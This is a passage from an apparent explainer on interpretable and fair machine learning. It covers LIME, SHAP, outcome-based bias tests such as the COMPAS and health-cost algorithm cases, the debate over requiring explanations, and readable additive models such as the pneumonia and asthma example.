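One explanation covers one applicant, and nobody has time to read 50,000. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure called SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"), which selects a small and varied set of cases. It arranges the explanations of n cases in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each part. The entry W_ij is the size of part j's weight in the explanation of case i, ignoring its sign. For text, the overall importance of part j is

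I_j = √(Σᵢ W_ij)

and a set V of cases has the coverage

c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ 1[W_ij > 0 for some i in V] · I_j

The bracket counts as 1 if part j appears in at least one of the chosen explanations and as 0 if it doesn't, so repeating a part doesn't increase coverage. SP-LIME looks for the set of at most B cases with the greatest coverage, where B is the number a person is willing to read. Finding the best set exactly is computationally hard, so the software adds one case at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

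Suppose B is 2 and the bank has refused three people. Ana's explanation lists the postcode (21) and missed payments (7), Ben's lists the postcode (28) and missed payments (9), and Cal's lists only income (9). The columns add up to 49, 16 and 9, and the importances are the square roots of these totals, 7, 4 and 3. Picking either Ana or Ben first gives a coverage of 7 + 4 = 11. The second pick is Cal, who adds 3, because picking both Ana and Ben would add nothing to the coverage.

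The square-root rule favours parts that matter in many cases, which makes bias against a small group harder to find. A part with a weight of 9 has an importance of about 95 if it appears in all of 1,000 explanations, but only 3 if it appears in one. An examiner who reads ten cases may well never see the rare pattern.

### Do the lists match the model?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose reasoning they could read. They trained classifiers to judge book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words per review. LIME's lists contained more than 90% of the words the classifiers had used. A simpler method, which deletes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction flips, did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect.

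They also simulated a choice between two models. They added ten meaningless features to the reviews. Each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both in the test data. They then repeatedly trained pairs of random forests until the two forests' validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but their test accuracies were at least 5% apart. Simulated users who relied on SP-LIME picked the better forest more often than those who relied on the alternatives.

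This is fairly good evidence that LIME can show which factors a model uses, at least when the model uses few of them. But the simulated users were designed to recognise every meaningless feature, so the results are not evidence that people will see what is wrong with those factors.

### The newsgroup classifier

The tests with real people used 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts to online discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Without the headers, the classifier relied instead on the names of frequent posters.

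To see how much this mattered, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second classifier on the posts after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| | Held-out newsgroup posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Judging by the ordinary test alone, anyone would have picked the original classifier, which did little better than chance on the web pages. The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. The workers compared the two classifiers' explanations of up to six documents side by side, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. Most chose correctly with every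 explanation method, and they did best with SP-LIME.

Every version included explanations, so the experiment compares ways of explaining but doesn't measure how much having an explanation helps. Ribeiro and colleagues do cite an earlier study of the same posts, in which participants failed to notice the problem even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. The workers also had an easier task than most examiners, since they knew one of the two classifiers was worse.

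In a second experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations, each showing ten words, and marked words to delete. The researchers then retrained the classifier separately for each person. Five new people worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which produced 250 classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and removed about 200 words when SP-LIME chose the documents. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know that those pages existed. The workers largely agreed on what to delete: of the 200 words, 174 were marked by at least half of them.

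This result is the more impressive of the two because the workers had to find the bad words themselves. But it depended on the faults being visible in a short list, and the faults in Verma's fake-news classifier were not.

The original classifier's score of 57.3% on the web pages was bad enough to reveal a problem without any explanation, but it didn't show which words to remove. LIME's advantage was that workers could improve the classifier without anyone collecting and labelling new pages.

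### Wolves, huskies and snow

In LIME's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right. The other two labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each image that had most influenced the prediction,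 and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is too large to be explained by chance in who took part, even with so few people. The fall in trust is less certain. If three students who had distrusted the classifier came to trust it, and all ten who had trusted it stopped, a split like that would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

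The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway. The classifier's two mistakes among the ten photographs also both pointed to snow, and nearly half of the students had worked this out before seeing an explanation. Someone examining a real model usually has no such hints. Researchers tested only later whether explanations reveal faults that people have no reason to suspect.

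Message headers and snow have nothing to do with social bias. Almost everyone knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, so a student who saw the snowy patches could tell that something was wrong. A postcode at the top of a list of factors is more ambiguous. A loan officer might see a sensible measure of local house prices, while someone who knew the city might recognise an area where an ethnic minority lives. The experiments suggest that people can recognise a bad factor when it is obviously irrelevant. They don't show whether people can do so when a factor predicts well but is objectionable for another reason.

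### Where LIME goes wrong

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge several limits. An explanation can mention only the parts that LIME switches on and off. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches will explain this, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. A linear explanation may also fail if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, but LIME can estimate how well the linear model fits the altered copies, like the 98% in the loan example, and show the user this figure. Ribeiro and colleagues also had no way yet to pick representative images with SP-LIME, and they left open how many altered copies an explanation needs.

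They called LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Regional Explanations* describes it as unstable, because different runs draw different copies and can give different results. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey the many attempts to fix this and other problems, and note that instability leaves people unsure of the source of the problem. For example, an examiner who sees postcode ranked first in one run and income first in the next can't tell whether the model is erratic or only the explanation.

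LIME's weights also vary with the width σ. In the loan example, a very small σ would count only single changes and give the postcode a weight of 24. A very large σ would count all eight combinations equally and give it a weight of 19.5. The postcode ranks first either way, but inputs with closer weights could change order. *Regional Explanations* notes that the width is hard to set when there are many inputs.

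LIME's results also depend on how parts of the input are switched off. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, used LIME on a photograph that a neural network had labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. The two patches with the highest weights, 0.4 and 0.3, were next to each other. When Sokol and Flach showed the network only the highest-weighted patch and painted every other patch in its own average colour, the probability was still 77%. Restoring the second patch raised it to only 81%, although its weight suggests a rise of 30 points. When they painted the hidden patches black instead, "Eskimo dog" was no longer among the network's top two answers. Loan data has the same problem, since income could get a very different weight if the reference income were £80,000 rather than £40,000.

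### SHAP, and how people use these methods now

The main alternative to LIME is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) bases it on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. For the refused applicant, the calculation starts from the reference case, with its 6% risk, and switches on the three parts one at a time, recording how far each moves the output. It repeats this for all six possible orders and averages each part's effect. The postcode gets 19.5 points, the missed payment 6 and the income 4.5.

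These add up to 30, exactly the difference between the reference case and the applicant's 36%. LIME's weights and constant add up to 35%, one point short. Lundberg and Lee call an exact match "local accuracy". They also want "missingness", meaning that an absent part scores zero, and "consistency", meaning that a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present. They prove that among explanations that add up a score for each part, only Shapley values have all three properties.

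They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses different closeness weights. The complete case and the empty one get infinite weight, which forces the regression to fit both exactly, and in the three-part example the other six combinations get equal weight. In practice, SHAP usually starts from the model's average output over many cases, whereas this example uses a single reference case.

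SHAP handles overlapping inputs somewhat better. If either the postcode or the branch is enough to add the 21 points, SHAP gives each 10.5, so the total is right even though each share still understates the pattern. SHAP doesn't use anyone's ethnicity either, so it still doesn't show the postcode's link to ethnicity.

Both methods are still widely used. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME article by January 2025. *XAI-Arena* (2026), which uses language models to judge the quality of explanations, still generates LIME explanations in much the original way, with 1,000 altered copies for each. SHAP seems to be more popular in finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of the firms using AI used some method of explanation, and 64% used Shapley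 values. The most common type of model in the survey was gradient boosting, which usually adds up many small decision trees, much like the bank's 800. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the international body of insurance supervisors suggests allowing complex AI if insurers also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising their limitations.

Recent comparisons also tend to favour SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) feeds feature attributions into a fairness check and gets more stable results on synthetic data with SHAP than with LIME. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), clinicians reviewing a heart-risk model gave SHAP's summary charts 4.5 out of 5 and LIME's explanations 3.1, and complained that LIME was too technical. These ratings measure clarity and usefulness, and a clear chart can still be wrong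 about the model. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) applies a version of SHAP to language models that write and summarise code, and 37 practitioners judged whether the scores matched their own understanding.

Checking an explanation is harder than producing one. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. About 71% had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to implement than because it was backed by rigorous research. Three-quarters found the explanations at least moderately helpful, though people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond. Yet 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and nearly a quarter had either not tested whether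 it was faithful to the model or had assumed that it was.

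## The view that testing outcomes is enough

If many people who use explanations can't check them, an examiner might do better to skip the explanation and measure what the model does to people. *Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) similarly argues that explanations are usually a means to another end, such as avoiding discrimination, and that treating the lack of an explanation as the problem draws attention away from other ways of reaching that end. To check whether its loan model is biased against an ethnic minority, a bank can start by counting how many members of that minority the model refuses.

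There is a strong case for testing outcomes. An outcome test needs only inputs, outputs and sometimes a record of what happened afterwards, so it works as well on a model with 800 trees or a neural network as on a three-term formula. It can detect a slight bias spread over thousands of decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that such a bias may not show in any single explanation. An outcome test also does not rely on someone recognising a bad factor in a list.

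### Four tests on one set of loans

Suppose the bank knows each borrower's ethnicity and runs its model on the 10,000 past loans it held back from training. It can then compare the model's decision on each loan with whether the borrower repaid it.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Repaid, model approves | 6,480 | 1,180 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 720 | 420 |
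| Defaulted, model approves | 320 | 120 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 480 | 280 |

The simplest test divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the other's:

selection-rate ratio = P(approved | minority) / P(approved | majority)

The model approves 1,300 of the 2,000 minority borrowers (65%) and 6,800 of the 8,000 majority borrowers (85%), which gives a ratio of 0.76. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted for employment decisions in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so the model would fail. The rule is only a rough guide, since with ten applicants in each group a single decision can change the result. It also doesn't take into account who repaid, so the bank could pass by approving extra minority applicants at random.

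A test of equal error rates does take repayment into account. It requires both of these to be the same in each group:

P(refused | repaid, group) and P(approved | defaulted, group)

The model wrongly refuses 10% of majority borrowers who repaid and 26% of minority borrowers who did. It also wrongly approves 40% of majority defaulters and 30% of minority defaulters, so both gaps favour the majority.

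Calibration asks whether a score means the same thing in each group. A model is calibrated if, for every score s and every group,

P(defaulted | score = s, group) = s

so that among people with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% default whichever group they belong to. A rougher version, called predictive parity, looks only at the people the model refuses. Of the 1,200 majority borrowers it refuses, 480 defaulted, and of the 700 minority borrowers, 280 did. That is 40% in both groups, so the model passes.

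Error rates and calibration can mislead in lending because the 10,000 records cover only people who received loans. Nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If earlier loan officers turned away most minority applicants, the 2,000 minority borrowers in the table may not be typical of minority applicants.

The last test compares pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute. Let f be the model's output, a and a′ two values of the attribute, and x everything else in the application. The average change over n applicants is

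Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ, a) − f(xᵢ, a′)|

If f is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, Δ is the share of applicants whose decision changes. The bank's model has no field for ethnicity, so the examiner has to change a proxy, in this case the postcode. For the refused applicant on £30,000, switching to an unmarked postcode cuts the predicted risk from 36% to 12% and turns the refusal into an approval.

Researchers tested people with paired inputs long before they tested models this way. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago nearly 5,000 invented CVs, each randomly assigned a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. CVs with white-sounding names received a response 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. The researchers could measure this gap without asking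 employers for their reasons.

### COMPAS and the choice of error measure

The best-known outcome test of an opaque model examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. For their 2016 article *Machine Bias*, Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They searched public records to see who had been charged with a new crime within two years, and treated scores of 5 and above as a prediction of reoffending.

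| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica took the third and fourth rows as evidence of bias. Black defendants who committed no further crime were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high score. Northpointe replied with figures like those in the last row, arguing that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups.

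Both sides had their arithmetic right. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why they could disagree in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low. For every N people in the group, the program correctly flags pN(1 − FNR). Since these make up a fraction PPV of everyone it flags, it must wrongly flag (1 − PPV)/PPV times as many. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

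FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose COMPAS had achieved a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% for both Black and white defendants. With reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the false positive rates would still have been 42% and 26% respectively. No program can equalise all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect.

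Someone who won't reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge reading the score wants it to mean the same thing whoever the defendant is. Choosing between these measures is a moral decision, so publishing the formula or explaining each score would not have settled this argument. That is a point in favour of outcome tests, although they don't make the choice either.

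The tests also depend on what counts as reoffending. Angwin and colleagues could count only crimes that led to a charge. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference between the groups, and the error affects every row of the table except the first.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) found a fault of this kind in the commercial algorithm that used predicted medical costs to find patients who needed extra care. The study used the algorithm's scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically considered patients with scores above the 97th percentile for an extra-care programme.

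The algorithm looked fair when tested against cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Obermeyer and colleagues then tested the scores against health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Black patients also cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions.

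To estimate the effect of this, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. A version of the algorithm that predicted a combination of health and cost removed 84% of the bias, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score.

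This is probably the best evidence for outcome testing. The test revealed a large bias in a model already in use, which explanations of individual scores would probably have missed, and it suggested a remedy. But the algorithm would have passed the usual calibration test against the label the developers had chosen. The researchers succeeded because they had an independent measure of health and knew that the algorithm predicted cost. The fact that it predicted cost is information about the model's design, not an explanation of any output, and a secretive company could withhold it.

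### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine already relies on tests of this sort. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood after half a century of use. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued from such cases that it is a mistake to require medical AI in general to be explainable. When the underlying causes are poorly understood, a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible theory. For instance, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed this was false. London would restrict each AI system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and compare it with existing care before doctors rely on it.

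Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, extends London's argument beyond medicine. Asking for an explanation often means asking for reasons, and Taylor doubts that an automated system has any. If such a system consistently favours the rich or holds back a minority, those outcomes are enough to justify a political response without a search for their source. But Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can secure fairness and the other goods people hoped to get from explanations.

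The comparison with drugs holds for accuracy but is weaker for discrimination. Whatever lithium's mechanism is, it can't treat a patient as inferior. But a bank that refuses someone because of their ethnicity may wrong them even if the prediction is accurate, so the reason for the refusal matters in a way that a drug's chemistry does not.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, makes a different argument against the demand for explanations. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on what kind of thing makes it. People expect a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she danced. One of his examples of an acceptable opaque model classifies photographs of moles as malignant or harmless. It outperforms dermatologists, who find it hard to say what malignant moles look like, and a positive classification leads to a biopsy. The model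 performs worse on people with dark skin, though Robbins points out that it doesn't use skin colour as a reason for anything. Comparing its accuracy across skin tones would reveal this poor performance directly.

Robbins does not recommend outcome tests for everything, however. He thinks a refused loan needs an explanation, and concludes that banks should not use opaque machine learning for lending. He argues that making the model explainable wouldn't help because of a "catch-22": an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write them into an ordinary program.

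The second step of this argument is doubtful. The bank may know that income and missed payments are acceptable grounds for a decision and that race is not, without knowing how much each missed payment should count at different incomes. It can use machine learning to estimate those weights and an explanation to check whether the model relies on unacceptable grounds. People can also recognise a bad reason that they would not have thought to list, such as classifying an animal as a wolf because the photograph contains snow.

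Krishnan's doubts are partly about the word "interpretability", because people who ask for it might want to understand the prediction, the model's inner workings or the justification for the prediction. In Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the argument, an account of how a neural network reached an output need not justify it, any more than a description of someone's neurons justifies their answer to a question. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, also argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness and the ability to contest decisions better than seeing inside the algorithm. This is a good objection to offering a causal account as a justification, but it has less force against using one to detect bias, because whether the postcode changed a score is a causal question. Krishnan doesn't claim to have shown decisively that the concept should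 be given up.

### A double standard for machines and people

Loan officers and other human decision-makers are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues argue that people who demand explainable AI often hold it to a higher standard than humans could meet. They cite evidence that people are often unaware of their own prejudices and that prejudicial media coverage influences judges as well as jurors. A judge may settle on the outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards. Even an empty reason can be persuasive. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the request included "because I have to make copies".

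Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They would accept an explanation that lists how much each factor counted or what would have changed the decision. But they reject the demand to see a model's internal workings, because nobody expects judges to show how their brains work. They also allow that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

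US lending cases show one way courts cope with opaque human decisions. According to *Big Data and Discrimination*, courts dealing with mortgage brokers looked at the lender's policy of giving them discretion rather than examining the brokers' decisions directly. This left it unclear exactly what the brokers had done wrong. When an algorithm prices a loan, rules built from data replace the broker's judgement.

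Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that a double standard is justified in some situations, though not in all. There are at least two plausible grounds for one. People who give a reason for a decision often feel bound to act consistently with it later, while software that explains a loan model has no such effect on the model. Models are also much easier to examine, so it isn't unfair to ask for more from them where it is easy to get. An examiner can run a model on thousands of altered applications under identical conditions, but a loan officer would soon notice the same application coming back with a different name.

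The comparison with people is a reason not to require an explanation of every parameter, but it is a poor defence of opacity. If loan officers hide prejudice behind plausible reasons, banks should test the officers too.

### Groups that nobody thought to compare

An examiner can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that bias measures always concern known attributes, which leaves the problems of obtaining those attributes and finding biases that nobody anticipated. The bank might not have its applicants' ethnicity on file. It could guess from names and postcodes, but errors in those guesses might hide a bias or suggest one that doesn't exist.

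Even with complete records, the examiner may compare the wrong groups. Suppose 400 people apply for loans, 100 from each of four groups.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% approved | 20% approved | 40% |
| Older | 20% approved | 60% approved | 40% |
| All ages | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The bank approves 40% of men, 40% of women, 40% of young people and 40% of older people, so the selection-rate ratio is 1 for both sex and age. Yet it approves young women at a third of the rate for young men, and older men at a third of the rate for older women.

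Comparing the four combinations solves the problem here, but the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so the bank's 10,000 records would average fewer than ten people in each. Including groups defined by only some of the attributes, such as all older men regardless of religion, brings the total to 59,048. An examiner who tested every group at the usual 5% significance level would expect around 3,000 false alarms from a model with no bias.

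Paired inputs work better if the model uses sex and age directly. Changing the applicant's sex then raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points for a young woman and lowers it by 40 for an older one. These changes average to zero, but Δ uses their absolute values, so it equals 0.4. The test is less useful if the model infers sex and age from proxies such as occupation.

Explanations can miss such a pattern too. Suppose someone uses SHAP to explain a young woman's 20% chance of approval by comparing her with an older man whose chance is also 20%. Changing the applicant's sex before age raises the chance by 40 points, but changing it after age lowers the chance by 40. SHAP averages these effects, so sex gets a score of zero. Age does too, so neither appears to matter.

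A harder problem is bias involving an attribute that nobody thinks to test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. They contained gender bias that nobody had intended and that people noticed only afterwards. Similarly, an examiner who tests a loan model for bias by ethnicity and sex will learn nothing about how it treats people with a disability that the records don't mention. This shows at most that outcome tests are incomplete, not that an explanation would have brought the neglected attribute to anyone's attention.

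### A gap and its causes

The bank now knows that its model wrongly refuses 26% of minority borrowers who repaid, compared with 10% of majority borrowers, but it doesn't know why. The model may be adding risk for marked postcodes, in which case the bank would have to drop that input. It may be relying on income, which is lower on average in the minority group, and the bank might then defend the model as it stands. Or the branch whose clerks left the missed-payments field empty may serve mostly majority customers, so that the model treats their blank records as a good sign. The bank would then have to repair its data.

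Matching people on other characteristics rules out some explanations for a difference in outcomes. Angwin and colleagues adjusted for defendants' age, sex, criminal history and later offending, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Race was not an input to COMPAS, so the difference must have come from something else in the data, but the adjusted comparison does not identify it.

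Further tests can help find a cause. Suppose the bank replaces every marked postcode with an unmarked one and runs the model on all 10,000 records again. If approvals rise from 65% to 78% in the minority group and from 85% to 87% in the majority, the selection-rate ratio goes up from 0.76 to 0.90. The postcode must then account for much of the gap. The bank still can't tell whether the people in those areas are riskier borrowers because of poverty or only look riskier because earlier lenders charged them more.

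Taylor describes a similar difficulty with loan histories. An applicant who wants to do better next time may only need to know that a short loan history led to the refusal. Someone judging the lender's fairness also needs to know why loan history counts. It might be evidence of responsible borrowing, or it might matter only because it correlates with wealth, which would make the policy less fair and more likely to entrench inequality. Measuring approval rates, or changing an input to see whether the decision changes, doesn't show which reason applies.

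### When a test is already an explanation

Rerunning the model with different postcodes is an explanation by Doshi-Velez and colleagues' definition, since it shows whether changing a factor would have changed the decision. Taylor reaches much the same conclusion on philosophical grounds, arguing that people can at least partly explain an event by identifying a difference-maker, something without which it would not have happened. If the applicant on £30,000 would have got the loan with an unmarked postcode, the postcode was a difference-maker.

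Part of the dispute is about terminology, because the same check can be called either an outcome test or an explanation. LIME makes the distinction even less clear, since it also works by altering inputs and comparing outputs.

Nobody would ordinarily call a comparison of whole groups an explanation. An examiner can't use a selection-rate ratio of 0.76, for example, to answer any of Doshi-Velez and colleagues' three questions about an individual refusal. The COMPAS and health-care studies show that such comparisons can reveal serious bias on their own, which refutes the claim that nobody can find bias without explanations. The studies don't show that examiners can always do without explanations, especially when they next have to find the cause of the bias.

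In a paired-input test, the examiner learns only about the attribute they chose to change. A method such as LIME varies every part of the input it can switch off and ranks those parts by their effect on the output, so postcode can rank first even if the examiner was looking only for sex discrimination.

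## The view that high-stakes models should be readable from the start

LIME can rank the postcode first among the inputs to the bank's 800 trees, but its weights are estimates from a second, simpler model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should rely on such estimates when someone's liberty or health is at stake, and that developers should instead build models people can read without a separate explanation.

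### Two models where one would do

Rudin uses the term "post hoc explanation" for a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the original, so it must be wrong for some inputs. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither model.

Even an imitation that makes the same predictions as the original model may compute them differently. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race, a second model could match the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. Anyone who took that rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model used race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model that included race to the COMPAS scores. She would call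 such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Opaque models also cause practical problems. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The model also requires more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for imitations of a whole model, but not for narrower statements. If rerunning the 800 trees with an unmarked postcode turns a refusal into an approval, the statement that the postcode made the difference is exactly true. The bank can also check, case by case, whether an imitation gives the same decision as the original. Checking whether both used the same factors is harder, so the race example is the more serious objection.

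### A model made of curves

A readable model can be more flexible than the short loan formula, in which an extra £1,000 of income always lowers the score by 0.05. A generalised additive model gives each input a curve instead of a single coefficient:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the value of input j, fⱼ is the curve for that input and β₀ is a baseline. When the outcome is death or default, E[y] is its probability p, and g turns p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). To get a prediction, a person reads the height of each curve at the input's value, adds the heights to the baseline and converts the total to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), as in the loan formula.

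In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built a model of this type to predict deaths from pneumonia. Its age curve is flat at about −0.25 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 by 86. A rise of one point would multiply the odds of death by 2.7.

A model with one curve per input can't capture cases where one input's effect depends on another. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for pairs of inputs, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as a heat map. They kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, one of which shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients. The best-known current software for such models is the explainable boosting machine (EBM).

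### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the type of model behind the loan formula. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

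The project also tried a method that learned readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern was in the data because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana noted in the lecture slides *IDEA2017* (2017) that they also tended to seek care sooner. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the model's predictions to decide who needed a bed could have sent them home.

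The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as deleting the asthma field and retraining, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked low-risk because they received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight they could set to zero or make positive.

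Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model, which had 46 inputs, on 9,847 patients from one of the project's data sets. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. They proposed deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk.

Suppose the asthma graph subtracts 0.4 from the log-odds of death. The baseline is about −2.1, since 10.9% of the patients died. A 45-year-old with asthma also gets −0.25 for age, so if the other terms cancel out, the total is −2.1 − 0.25 − 0.4 = −2.75, a 6% risk of death. Deleting the asthma graph raises the risk to 8.7%, and changing −0.4 to +0.4 raises it to 12.5%. A hospital that admitted everyone above 8% would send this patient home under the original model but admit them after either change.

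The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The readable rules of the 1990s had missed the chest-pain pattern, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. So a readable model of the same patients can leave out a pattern that an opaque model uses.

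### Why accuracy would not have shown the fault

The 4,352 patients held back for testing came from the same records, so those with asthma had received the same intensive treatment. The asthma pattern should therefore have helped the model predict who died, and repairing it would probably make the test score slightly worse. A calibration test would not have revealed the problem either, because the patients with asthma did die less often. In slides from 2022, Caruana calls the unrepaired model correct for a health insurer, which needs to know what happens to patients under their usual care. However, the model is dangerous for someone deciding whether to provide that care.

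However, an examiner could have found the pattern in a neural network by switching the asthma field on and off. The examiner would not have needed to suspect asthma, since 46 inputs are few enough to test one by one, and a method like LIME might also have listed asthma as a factor. The case is good evidence that experts can recognise a dangerous pattern when they see which factors count, but weaker evidence that only a readable model could have shown them those factors.

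### What readable models cost in accuracy

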